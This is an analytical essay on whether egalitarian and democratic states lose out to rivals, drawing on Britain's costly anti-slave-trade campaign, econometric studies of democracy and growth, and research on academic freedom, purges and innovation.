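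A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose average welfare is 60 in equal states and 40 in unequal ones. Equal states are slightly stronger, so almost everyone lives in one. A new farming method then raises welfare by 5 points in both kinds of state, but it also lets a few overseers control a large workforce, which makes unequal states much stronger. If unequal states conquer or outgrow the equal ones, or the equal ones copy them to survive, average welfare falls from about 60 to 45, even though the invention would have helped everyone if the states had stayed as they were.

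Competition can also have the opposite effect. A weapon that is effective only when many willing soldiers use it might strengthen governments that ordinary people want to defend. People could then be better off overall, despite the harm the weapon does.

Dafoe's best historical example is farming. He told 80,000 Hours that the health and welfare of the median person probably fell during the period between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and that farming gave rise to inequality and warfare. Farmland can feed far more people than the same area of wild land, so farmers could outnumber their foraging neighbours even if each farmer lived worse. Foragers who refused to farm risked losing their land to farmers.

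Many historians and sociologists of technology would object that this leaves out human choice. When they study how a particular machine developed, they find people with competing visions and plenty of dead ends. Early bicycle designers, for example, did not know what the bicycle would end up looking like. Dafoe thinks such studies explain individual decisions well but are poorly suited to explaining why whole societies move in the same direction. In *Gradual Disempowerment*'s summary of his view, people can be free to make uncompetitive choices locally and temporarily, but competition constrains what happens on a large scale.

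Much depends on how long "temporarily" lasts. Farming took thousands of years to spread, and some foraging societies survived into modern times. If an egalitarian state can resist for three hundred years, its citizens may reasonably care more about those centuries than about the eventual outcome, and a new invention may shift the advantage back before they are over. The argument is a convincing reason to expect pressure from technology, but we can't infer from it how fast that pressure works. For that we need cases in which a state accepted a measurable loss for the sake of a value.

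### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

When Parliament abolished the British slave trade in 1807, Britain gave up a business it dominated. British ships had carried 52% of the enslaved people transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. Britain then spent sixty years using persuasion, bribery and force to make other countries stop too. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive international moral effort in modern history.

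"Explaining Costly International Moral Action" estimates that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost the country an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. This figure combines government spending with losses to British businesses and consumers.

| Loss to Britain | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
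| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies sold to slavers | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total given by Kaufmann and Pape | 1.78% |

The eight items add up to 1.95%. The 0.17-point difference from the stated total equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so the total may leave those out to avoid counting some goods twice.

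A bigger uncertainty is how Britons would otherwise have used their money and ships. If a Liverpool merchant switched from carrying slaves to carrying cotton, Britain lost only the difference between the two profits. Lost trade makes up most of the estimate, so the true cost could be much lower if merchants found other business easily.

Abolition was probably still a real sacrifice for Britain. The historian Eric Williams argued that slavery in the sugar islands was already declining and that abolition suited British capitalism, but Kaufmann and Pape say scholars now regard this view as discredited. Many Britons also knew abolition would cost them money. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. In 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the colonies, and officials expected this to require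 a 4% rise in taxes for ten years.

A level cost of 1.78% is small. If Britain's economy was growing at 2% a year, the campaign set it back by less than a year. Britons would have invested some of the lost income, so part of the loss was a growth cost. But if they would have invested a tenth of it at a return of 10%, growth slowed by only about 0.02 percentage points a year, which made the economy about 1% smaller after sixty years.

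The sugar planters did much worse. British West Indian production fell by nearly a quarter in the thirty-five years after abolition, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Britain's share of the world's sugar dropped from 55% in 1805 to 15% by 1850. Within this one industry, competition made the humane policy very damaging to British producers and benefited countries that kept importing slaves. Britain could bear the loss because sugar from its West Indian colonies had been worth only about 4% of its national income. A country that lived mainly on sugar would have found such a loss much harder to bear.

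British consumers would also pay only so much to oppose slavery. From 1835 to 1846, duties that protected British sugar from cheaper slave-grown sugar cost them at least £5 million a year. Parliament then equalised the duties, which made slave-grown sugar cheaper in Britain while the navy was still intercepting slave ships.

Britain's anti-slavery patrols achieved less than their fame suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that over 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was assigned to them at the peak, around 1850. The patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but slavers shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850 alone. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* warns against mythologising the campaign and suggests that liberals should use force sparingly. The largest gain came in 1850, when Brazil passed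 a law against the trade, and British coercion helped bring about the decision to enforce a ban.

### Was Britain a special case?

Britain had the world's strongest navy and no land border with another great power. Perhaps it could act on its conscience only because no other state was in a position to exploit the resulting losses. By 1807 its victory at Trafalgar had removed most of the danger of a French invasion, although the war with Napoleon continued.

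Sea power contributed little to the size of Britain's sacrifice. Naval, diplomatic and legal work accounted for less than 3% of Kaufmann and Pape's total. Most of the rest came from giving up the slave trade and slave labour, which a country without a navy could also have done. The navy could not stop all foreign slavers. International law protected merchant ships in peacetime so strongly that slavers could often escape by flying another country's flag, and Britain never obtained search agreements with every maritime nation.

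Britain's dominance helped it push other states out of the slave trade. A weaker state that gave up slavery could not have stopped its rivals from profiting from it, but Britain could send warships against Brazil. Once its rivals also stopped importing slaves, Britain was no longer at the same disadvantage. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

The campaign ran into trouble when it offended countries that could hurt Britain. About 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease, and it contributed to war scares with the United States and Spain. In 1841 the French public became furious that British warships were stopping French merchant ships, and in 1845 Britain had to accept the suspension of its search agreement with France. The quarrel also helped to push Britain towards an alliance with Russia. Kaufmann and Pape think this made the tsar overconfident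 about British support and so contributed to the Crimean War. The 1.78% figure includes none of these harms, although they could have mattered most for a less secure country.

The objection is partly right. Britain's position made it safer to continue the campaign and much easier to force others to follow. We can't infer from its survival that Belgium or Brazil could have done the same. But the campaign never came close to endangering Britain's survival or its place among the great powers, so Britain could spare at least 1.78% of its income, and may have been able to spare several times more.

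Even if leading powers have this much slack, they rarely use it to help foreigners. Kaufmann and Pape found only one clear case of such a costly campaign, Britain's against the slave trade, and they explain its rarity mainly by a lack of will. The abolitionists who kept up the pressure were largely religious Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a corruption that threatened England's own soul. They never had a majority, but at several points the main parties needed their support. Without their commitment and the luck of being needed, Britain could have had the same slack and not used it to end the slave trade.

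Foreign aid fits this explanation. From 1975 to 1996, the rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gave an average of 0.23% of national income in aid that recipients did not have to spend on the donor's goods. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81%, and no rival conquered or impoverished it as a result. The others could probably have given more without endangering themselves, but their voters and governments preferred to spend the money on other things.

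## Do democracies grow faster than autocracies?

Between 1960 and 2010, yearly output per person averaged $8,149 in democracies and $2,074 in autocracies, in 2000 dollars (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, 2019). The gap is nearly fourfold, but democracies differ from autocracies in many ways besides how they choose their rulers. For instance, secondary-school enrolment averaged 76% in democracies and 45% in autocracies. Schooling, geography and colonial history could each make a country both richer and more likely to hold elections.

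Wealth also protects democracies once they exist. *The Influence of Democracy on Economic Growth* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, describes a landmark 2000 study by Adam Przeworski and colleagues. They concluded that getting richer does not turn an autocracy into a democracy, but that democracies rarely collapse in rich countries and often do in poor ones. Rich countries would therefore end up mostly democratic even if democracy did nothing for growth.

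The obvious remedy is to compare each country with itself before and after its regime changed, but regimes change rarely. Acemoglu and colleagues count 122 moves to democracy and 71 moves away from it in half a century, and some countries account for several. Argentina, for example, held elections in 1973, lost its democracy to a coup in 1976 and regained it in 1983.

Transitions also tend to follow economic trouble. Suppose an economy shrinks from 100 to 90 in a debt crisis, the dictator falls, and output climbs back to 100 over the next five years, as it would have anyway. A researcher who looks at growth after the transition sees about 2% a year and may credit democracy. Another who compares average income before and after finds that the democracy is poorer than the dictatorship was. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that this explains some of the contradictions in earlier work, where studies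 of growth rates tended to find that democracy helped and studies of income levels generally found no effect.

### How Acemoglu and colleagues reached 20%

The paper's sample covers 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. It counts a country as democratic in a given year if Freedom House rates it free or partly free and its Polity score is positive, with other sources filling the gaps. This bar is low enough that Bangladesh and Nepal passed it in 2010. The paper notes that a democratic transition would bring North Korea closer to countries like these, without turning it into South Korea.

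The main model predicts a country's output per head this year from its regime and its recent past:

y(t) = β × D(t) + γ₁ × y(t−1) + γ₂ × y(t−2) + γ₃ × y(t−3) + γ₄ × y(t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of output per head, so small changes in y are roughly percentage changes in output per head, and D is 1 in a democracy and 0 otherwise. The country effect, also called a fixed effect, absorbs whatever stays the same about a country, such as its coastline or its colonial past. The year effect absorbs whatever hits all countries alike, such as a worldwide recession. The four earlier values of output account for the crises by letting the model compare a country that slumped and then democratised with countries that had a similar slump and remained autocracies.

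Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that democracy adds 0.787% to output per head in the first year. The four γ terms, which are the coefficients on output in the previous four years, sum to 0.963, so most of that gain carries over into later years, when democracy adds a little more. In the model, the total gain reaches 17% after 25 years and approaches 0.787 / (1 − 0.963), or about 21%, in the long run. The 95% confidence interval for the long-run figure is wide, from about 7% to 35%.

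In this model, democracy raises the level of income, but growth eventually returns to its old pace. Autocracy therefore lowers income without lowering long-run growth. Acemoglu and colleagues also tried a version in which democracy permanently changes the growth rate. In that version, democracy added 1.8 percentage points to growth each year, and the gain reached 45% after 25 years and would keep compounding. They prefer the first version because the second assumes that shocks to output never fade, and a statistical test rejected that assumption.

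They checked the result with a method that doesn't assume a fixed formula for how output evolves. For each country that democratised, they used autocracies with similar recent output to estimate how its economy would have grown if it had stayed an autocracy. The gain was about 4% in years five to nine and 8% in years ten to fourteen, and it reached 24% in years twenty to twenty-four. Countries that moved from democracy to autocracy had losses of about the same size, though those estimates are less certain.

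Neither method can rule out a hidden change that causes both democracy and growth. A rising middle class, for example, might demand elections and also start businesses. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for an instrument, something that pushes countries towards democracy but has no other effect on their economies. They based it on regional waves of regime change. Much of Latin America turned autocratic in the 1970s and democratic again in the 1980s and early 1990s, and protests and ideas seem to have spread from one country to the next. Each country's instrument is the share of democracies among the other countries in its region that started the period with the same type of regime.

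This method gave a gain of 25% after 25 years, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about zero to 50%. Neighbours might also share economic booms, in which case the waves would affect growth by a route other than democracy. The estimates stayed similar or rose with controls for regional output, trade and unrest, so shared booms are less likely to explain the result.

The same study finds several ways democracy might raise income: new democracies collect more taxes, enrol more children in school, reduce child mortality and carry out more economic reforms. It finds no effect on total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital do not explain. On this evidence, democracies grow by investing more in their people and economies, and the claim that they innovate more needs other evidence. The gain in income did not depend on how rich a country was when it democratised, contrary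 to the common view that poor countries need a strong ruler first. It was somewhat larger where more people had secondary schooling.

### How fragile is the result?

In a comment also titled *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Eberhardt (2019) removed small parts of the data to see how much the estimates changed. The simplest estimate, from the main model, held up fairly well. The estimate based on regional waves lost statistical significance when he dropped countries with short records, which made up about 7% of the observations. It also lost significance when he left out 2010, but leaving out both 2009 and 2010 restored the original result. The effect may still be real, but an estimate this sensitive to the sample is a poor guide to its exact size.

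Eberhardt suspects that the problem comes from assuming that all countries respond to democracy, and recover from shocks, in the same way. The comment instead estimates a separate effect for each of up to 86 countries that changed regime, and uses 42 countries that were never democratic to track worldwide shocks that hit some economies harder than others. The average long-run gain is about 10%, half the original figure, and it stays positive when parts of the sample are removed.

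The positive finding may also depend on unusual observations. Jiao (2026), in *A Simple Robust Procedure in Instrumental Variables Regression*, reran the regional-wave analysis with a method that repeatedly removes the cases that fit the model worst, and the estimate was no longer clearly different from zero. This weakens the evidence that democracy raises growth, but Jiao also found little evidence that democracy slows it.

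### Has democracy become a handicap since 2000?

In *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century*, Narita (2025) found that from 2001 to 2019, countries that scored one standard deviation higher on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index grew 1.6 percentage points a year more slowly. Mexico and Denmark differ by about one standard deviation, and China and the United States by about three. Narita found no such pattern in the 1980s and 1990s.

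To test whether democracy caused the slower growth, Narita used five sets of instruments, all well known from earlier research on why some countries are rich:

- the death rate among early European settlers
- population density in the 1500s
- whether the legal system came from Britain
- the share of people who speak English or another major Western European language
- which crops and minerals a country produces

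Each of these five factors helps predict how democratic a country is today. For example, Europeans tended to settle where they were likely to survive, and they set up institutions there that protected individual liberties. The median of the five estimates is that a one-standard-deviation increase in democracy lowers growth by 2.2 percentage points a year. The result is similar for 2001 to 2013 when growth is measured by the brightness of lights at night, which satellites record and governments cannot easily fake.

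Narita's explanation is that many democracies turned to populism and protectionism. They had larger increases in polarisation, hate speech and trade barriers than autocracies did, and their investment and trade stagnated. If this is right, the handicap comes from how voters and politicians behaved in one period, and it could shrink again if they behaved differently.

The causal claim is less secure than the agreement among the five methods suggests. Settler deaths in the eighteenth century can be used to estimate democracy's effect on recent growth only if they influence that growth solely through democracy. But colonial history also shaped what countries export, and the prices of many raw materials rose steeply in the 2000s. One instrument even includes whether a country mines copper. Narita got similar results with methods that allow for some faulty instruments, but these methods offer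 less protection if most of the instruments share the same fault.

The size of the effect is also hard to accept. Taken literally, it implies that the United States would have grown 6.6 percentage points a year faster with China's political system. No large economy as rich as the United States has sustained growth that fast in modern times.

Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens to a country when it becomes democratic, while Narita mainly asks whether countries that were already more democratic grew more slowly than others. Narita also looked at countries that became more democratic after 2000. They too tended to grow more slowly, but the data were too weak to establish a cause.

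The simple pattern still matters for competition between states, whatever its cause. Narita measures growth in total output, which also rises with population, and total output matters more than income per head when a state pays for an army. Autocracies as a group gained ground in those two decades. Democracy's effect on growth may also vary between eras, so an average from 1960 to 2010 may not apply to other periods.

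### Were the new democracies already on a faster path?

South Korea, which Acemoglu and colleagues use as an example, grew quickly after it became a democracy in the late 1980s, but it had also grown quickly for decades under military rulers. Their model allows South Korea to be permanently richer or poorer than other countries for reasons unrelated to democracy. But it also assumes parallel trends, meaning that all countries would have the same long-run growth rate if their regimes stayed the same. If this assumption is wrong, the estimated effect of democracy may include growth that would have happened anyway.

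Pesaran and Smith re-estimated the effect with the same data. They left out countries with fewer than twenty years of figures, because they could not estimate a country's own trend from so short a record, which reduced the sample from 175 countries to 148. When they assumed parallel trends, they got nearly the same result as the original study. When they let countries benefit to different degrees from worldwide technical progress, the long-run effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

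A footnote in the original study gives slight evidence of this. When Acemoglu and colleagues gave each country its own straight-line trend, the estimated long-run gain fell from 21% to 6.1%.

Removing national trends from the data can also remove part of democracy's effect. If democracy raises income gradually over 25 years, the gain looks much like a national trend in a record of 50 years or less. The 6.1% estimate is therefore probably too low, though the 21% estimate may be too high.

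Another way around the problem is to compare a single country with a close match. In *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units*, Koumou and Tsyawo (2026) compare Benin, which democratised around 1990, with neighbouring Togo, which has a similar colonial history and the same currency. Koumou and Tsyawo estimate that without democracy Benin's economy would have been 6.4% smaller on average from 1993 to 2018. The comparison avoids pooling countries that have little in common, but anything else that set Togo back in those years would show up as a benefit of democracy in Benin.

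### Help from powerful friends

A country that holds free elections may find it easier to get loans and trade deals from Western governments. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (Fan 2026) examines how much such relationships matter for growth. Fan used a language model to compile 373,020 events between countries from 1960 to 2024, including treaties, sanctions and wars, and to score how friendly or hostile each one was. Human coders checked a sample of 856 events and found that the model had made up three. Fan used the scores to measure how well each country got on with 24 major nations.

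A lasting improvement of one standard deviation in these relations was followed by output per head about 10% higher after 25 years. Russia's relations worsened by about one standard deviation between 2005 and 2015.

Countries that democratise tend to move closer to the West. When Fan accounts for this, the estimated effect of democracy on growth falls, mostly in the short and medium term, while the long-run benefit remains. Part of democracy's early advantage may therefore come from how other states treat new democracies.

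That part is a real gain for the country, but it depends on which states are most powerful. Fan finds that output also rose after relations improved with major nations outside the West. If the richest and strongest states were autocracies that favoured other autocracies, a government might gain in the same way by cancelling elections. The long-run benefit is better evidence that democracies govern their economies well.

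### What the data can detect

Existing data may never be enough to resolve some of these disagreements. Since 2000, researchers have published more than 1,100 cross-national studies of democracy's effects. In *What Can We Learn about the Effects of Democracy Using Cross-National Data?*, Doucette (2024) asked how large an effect would have to be for such a study to find it.

Doucette shuffled real records of income and democracy for about 180 countries from 1800 to 2015, so that one country's income history might be paired with another's political history. The shuffling removed any true link between the two but kept the slumps, booms and long-lived regimes of real data. Doucette then added an artificial benefit of democracy, ran the standard analysis and recorded whether it detected the benefit. He repeated the whole procedure ten thousand times for each size of effect.

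The usual standard is that a study should detect a real effect at least 80% of the time. The analysis met this standard only if democracy made countries about 16% richer, or raised yearly growth by about 0.5 percentage points. With 75 countries, the effect on income had to be about 24%. Shorter periods also make real effects harder to detect, because they contain fewer regime changes. By the measure of democracy Doucette uses, 92 countries changed regime over the full period, but only 48 did after 1970.

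The true effects are probably smaller than these thresholds. Doucette also ran many versions of the analysis on the real data, varying the choices on which earlier studies differ. In the average estimate, democracies were 9% richer, with the middle half of the estimates between 5% and 13%. They also grew 0.4 percentage points a year faster, with the middle half between 0.27 and 0.53.

If estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect, Doucette's thresholds imply that a study would detect a true 9% effect on income slightly more than a third of the time. Studies that detected it would estimate it at about 15% on average, because only overestimates would be statistically significant. For a growth effect of 0.4 points, the chance of detection is about three in five. Journals tend to publish significant results, so the published average is likely to be too high.

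Failing to find an effect is also weak evidence that there is none. When Pesaran and Smith's estimate is no longer statistically significant, the true effect could still be 5% or 10%. Researchers often check whether countries were on the same path before they democratised, but Doucette finds that these checks would miss all but very large differences. Claims that democracy works better in some kinds of country than in others are weaker still. Even if the average effect were 16% and one group gained far more than another, the standard analysis would usually miss the difference.

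### Can we believe the dictators' figures?

Estimates that rely on official output figures have another weakness, since autocrats can often get away with exaggerating them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with the light that satellites record at night. Light tends to increase with economic activity, and statistics officials cannot change it. The data covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the paper. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies.

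Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that true growth of 2% becomes 2.7% in the official figures. Light and output might be related differently in autocracies for innocent reasons, such as a larger mining industry. But the gap persisted when he accounted for many differences between countries, and it grew when governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so. Innocent differences also would not explain why, as Martinez adds in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A*, the excess appears in public investment and government consumption, which outsiders cannot easily check, but not in trade, where the other country keeps its own records.

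An overstatement of 0.7 points a year is larger than the 0.4-point gap between the two regime types. If autocracies overstated growth by that much every year and never corrected it, their reported output would be about 19% too high after 25 years. Studies that compare new democracies with continuing autocracies would then miss roughly half of the true benefit. This is a high-end guess, since governments sometimes revise their figures and the 35% is only an average. Still, the error very probably makes democracy look less useful than it is.

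Exaggerated growth figures do not explain Narita's results, because night lights also grew more slowly in democracies. But the lights grew by 6.8% a year in the average country, far faster than output, perhaps partly because poor countries were connecting towns and villages to the grid. If autocracies were more likely to be doing this, their lights would overstate their economic growth.

### Not all autocracies are alike

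Autocracies include both the fastest-growing countries and some of the slowest, while growth in democracies varies less. Part of the explanation may be that some autocracies constrain their leaders more than others. The Democracy Action Lab describes a 2025 study by Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu that separates personalist autocracies, where one leader holds power with few constraints, from institutionalised ones, where a party or other body limits what the leader can do. The study found that annual growth was about one percentage point lower in personalist autocracies than in democracies, while growth in institutionalised autocracies was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies.

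If this holds up, an average gap of 0.4 points combines a large penalty for some autocracies with little or none for others. Competition through growth would then put pressure on one-man rule but very little on a disciplined ruling party, even one that jails its critics. Doucette's warning also applies here, since finding no clear difference between institutionalised autocracies and democracies does not show that they perform equally well.

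The Democracy Action Lab also describes a review by Colagrossi and colleagues of 188 studies containing more than 2,000 estimates. On average, these studies find that democracy raises growth, but the direct effect is often no longer significant once they control for education and other human capital. But if democracy raises growth partly by getting more children into school, controlling for schooling hides some of democracy's effect.

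### How large could the gap be?

The table gives the main estimates in percentage points of growth a year, with positive numbers favouring democracy. Where a study gives only a gain in income, the table spreads that gain over 25 years.

| Estimate | Gain in income | Growth gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues, main model | 17% after 25 years | 0.7 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, regional waves | 25% after 25 years | 1.0 |
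| Acemoglu and colleagues, permanent effect on growth | 45% after 25 years | 1.8 |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, separate national trends | 6% in the long run | 0.2 |
| Eberhardt | 10% in the long run | 0.4 |
| Doucette, middle half of many versions | 5% to 13% | 0.27 to 0.53 |
| Blattman and colleagues, against personalist autocracies | – | about 1 |
| Blattman and colleagues, against institutionalised autocracies | – | about 0 |
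| Narita, 2001–2019, per standard deviation of democracy | – | −2.2 |

The highest and lowest estimates rest on the most doubtful assumptions. The 1.8-point advantage for democracies requires that shocks to output never fade, and the 2.2-point disadvantage requires that colonial history affects recent growth only through democracy. Most of the other evidence is consistent with democracies growing between zero and one percentage point a year faster, with 0.4 as a reasonable central guess. The true figure could be higher if autocracies exaggerate their growth as much as Martinez estimates. It could also be close to zero when democracies are compared with well-organised autocracies, or negative for the period since 2000.

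It is even less clear whether the growth advantage lasts. Growing 0.4 percentage points faster each year makes a country 9% richer after about 22 years, so Doucette's two central figures are equally consistent with an advantage that ends after a generation and one that continues for a century. In the estimates by Acemoglu and colleagues that do not assume a formula for output, the gain levels off after 20 to 25 years, which suggests that democracy raises income without permanently raising growth. But the standard error by then is nearly ten percentage points, so these estimates could easily miss a slow continuing rise.

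## Do liberal states innovate more?

Schools and investment can make a country richer for a generation, but growth eventually slows unless people keep finding new ways to do things. If liberal states invent more, their growth advantage could last much longer. The philosopher Karl Popper and the economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reasons to expect liberal states to invent more.

Popper thought that knowledge grows when people propose ideas and others try to prove them wrong. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he applied this to politics, arguing that any reform has unintended effects and that even a well-meaning dictator will struggle to learn about them if complaining is dangerous. Researchers now call the idea that democracy promotes innovation the Popper hypothesis.

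Hayek's argument starts from how little any one person knows. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he observed that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and rarely reaches a central planner in time. He later added that nobody can predict who will make the next discovery, so it helps to let many people try. Suppose a problem has ten unrelated approaches, each with a one in ten chance of working. If ten teams each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, compared with 10% if a ministry makes them all use the same approach.

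This is a more direct argument for markets and independent laboratories than for elections. An autocracy that lets private firms make their own decisions can get much of the same benefit.

Autocracies also have advantages. A ruler who doesn't need voters' approval can move money and engineers into one project, as the Soviet Union did before it launched the first satellite in 1957. Autocracies can also copy what freer countries have invented. Wig, Dahlum and Gjerløw argue that dictators weigh the economic and technological gains from science against the danger it poses to their rule. A dictator might therefore fund rocket engineering generously but close sociology departments.

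### What happens to patents after a country democratises?

Democracies produce more innovation than autocracies, but that could be because they are richer. In *Does democracy cause innovation?*, Gao, Zang and colleagues (2017) tested the Popper hypothesis, that democracy itself causes innovation, on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010. They compared how patenting changed in countries that became democratic with how it changed elsewhere over the same years. Democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, how often later patents cited them, or their originality.

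Wang, Feng and colleagues studied 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 in *The impacts of democracy on innovation* and reached a conclusion more favourable to democracy. They counted trademark applications as well as patent applications, though a trademark may protect only a new brand name rather than an invention. The two studies also used different methods, countries and years, so it is hard to tell why they disagree.

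Patents are a poor way to compare invention across regimes. The Soviet Union mostly gave its inventors certificates instead of patents, while Chinese local governments long paid firms to file patents, which rewarded filing more than inventing. Most countries that democratised in these decades were also far from the technological frontier. Countries such as Benin and Nepal had few laboratories that could benefit from greater freedom, so any effect on invention might take decades to appear. As with growth, a study that finds no effect may have too little data to detect a moderate one.

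### Does it matter more whether researchers are free?

Elections affect laboratories only indirectly, so some economists have studied academic freedom instead. *Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) estimates that raising academic freedom by one standard deviation increases a country's patent applications by 41% and citations to its patents by 29%. The data include 62.8 million patent applications from 157 countries between 1900 and 2015 (LSE, 2023). According to the Technical University of Munich (2024), the result held up when the team checked whether general freedom in society explained the link, and whether low innovation had led governments to loosen their control of universities.

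An effect of 41% is still hard to take at face value. Experts assigned the freedom scores for 1900 or 1930 in retrospect, and they may rate universities as freer because they know what great work came out of them. But the finding is compatible with Gao and colleagues' result, because an election doesn't immediately free universities and some autocrats leave their physicists alone. Invention may depend on academic freedom rather than on democracy as a whole, and an autocracy could in principle grant that freedom.

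*Dictators, Democracies, and Discoveries* suggests that autocracies rarely manage this in every field. It uses data on universities, scientists and major discoveries since 1900 to examine what happened after a country's political institutions sharply improved or deteriorated. Countries with better institutions built larger academic sectors and produced more frontier work per researcher. Autocracies excelled in some areas but explored fewer, as Hayek's argument would predict.

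Censorship probably explains part of this. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) compares it to a tax on information. When a government blocks websites to stop people organising protests, its chemists also find it harder to read foreign research and share their own.

Purges show more directly what repression does to science. After a coup attempt in July 2016, the Turkish government dismissed 3,452 of the 60,385 professors at state universities, or 5.7%. Hosoglu and Aktürk (2024), in *The aftereffects of mass dismissals and detentions of academics at Turkish universities*, compared later publication output with a projection of the 2012 to 2016 trend. Output was 13.8% below the projection in 2017 and still 12% below in 2019. Both shortfalls are more than twice the share of professors dismissed, which suggests that those who kept their jobs also published less.

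The projection may be too high, because publications had grown by more than half in four years and that growth might have slowed anyway. A comparison between universities is more convincing. The table uses Hosoglu and Aktürk's figures for the average number of publications per university.

| Share of professors dismissed | Change in publications, 2016 to 2017 | Change in publications, 2016 to 2019 |
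|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | −6% | +10% |
| 5% to 10% | −10% | +9% |
| Over 10% | −14% | +5% |

Publications fell more in 2017 at universities that lost more people. They then recovered at least as fast there as at other universities, but by 2019 they had still grown less since 2016. However, publications at the worst-hit universities had already begun to fall in 2016, when few of the dismissals could have affected published work. The government also hired many new academics, and by 2019 publications per academic were only about 2% below their 2016 level. The purge disrupted research, but the lasting loss in volume per academic was small, though the replacements may have done worse work.

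Nazi Germany lost far more, about 19% of its university teachers, through dismissals and resignations. Many of them went to work for its future enemies. In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Moser, Voena and Waldinger found that American patenting rose by 31% in the fields of the chemists who fled to the United States. A purge can therefore strengthen a state's rivals as well as weaken the state itself.

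Elected governments interfere with research too. Scientific American's *See how academic freedom is changing around the world* reports that academic freedom fell significantly in 50 of 179 countries or territories between 2015 and 2025, and improved in only nine. The US government had cancelled or suspended 1,996 National Science Foundation grants by January 2026. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of how political pressure affects economists, notes that there is little evidence on how such shocks change what scholars choose to study.

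### Inventing, copying and spreading

A poor country can grow for decades by importing machines designed elsewhere, which requires few original thinkers. Marginal Revolution's *Is innovation democracy's unique advantage?* (2018) quotes a paper by Rui Tang and Shiping Tang, who argue that liberty gives democracies their greatest advantage once growth depends on innovation. If they are right, averages over 150 countries show little of the effect, because few of those countries are at the technological frontier.

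China is the obvious counterexample to the claim that liberal states innovate more. Asialink's *How China achieved innovation without freedom* points out that China has overtaken Japan, Germany and France to rank tenth in the Global Innovation Index, and that the Chinese company DJI sells more than 70% of the world's commercial drones.

Autocracies can also correct some of their own mistakes without a free press. From 2012, China's leaders removed many corrupt officials. *Anticorruption, Government Subsidies, and Innovation* finds that research subsidies then depended more on firms' merit and were more closely linked to later innovation. But *How Anticorruption Enforcement Shapes R&D Subsidies and Firm Innovation in China*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, reports that where officials kept their posts, fear of prosecution reduced corrupt awards without making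 them better at choosing firms overall.

A state whose repression stifles invention can still grow as fast as the leader by copying its technology. If it always adopts new technology five years after the leader, and the leader's productivity grows by 2% a year, its own productivity stays about 10% lower. It grows more slowly than the leader if the delay keeps getting longer, perhaps because the newest technology is harder to copy or because the leader stops sharing it.

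After a country invents or copies a technology, its people still have to put it to use. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power depends more on how widely a technology spreads through the economy than on who invents it. He focuses mainly on general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which raise productivity in many industries but only after decades of adaptation. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding argues that this happened because America trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread new ways of making machines from one industry to the next.

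Germany was the less democratic of the two, but Ding attributes the outcome mainly to engineering skills. In his other cases, the winners and losers don't divide clearly by type of government. Japan was a democracy when it led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, and it still failed to overtake the United States. Ding has also found that China does much worse at spreading technology than at inventing it, so rankings like the Global Innovation Index may exaggerate its strength. An autocracy could, however, train more engineers without becoming democratic.

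### How protests in China produced more software

Some technologies are useful to a ruler because they help control people. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China, where local governments buy software to identify people filmed by street cameras. One police contract, signed in Heilongjiang Province in 2018, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

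The study linked 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 to a database of almost three million government contracts. When unrest in a prefecture (a unit of local government) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so the police were probably reacting to it.

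A struggling local economy might still cause both protests and police spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather as an instrument, since a thunderstorm can affect whether a crowd gathers but is not itself a reason for police to buy software. They combined local weather with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China that day. The estimated effect was larger with this instrument, 0.35 to 0.38, but it depends partly on how the data are randomly split, and the median over a hundred splits was 0.24.

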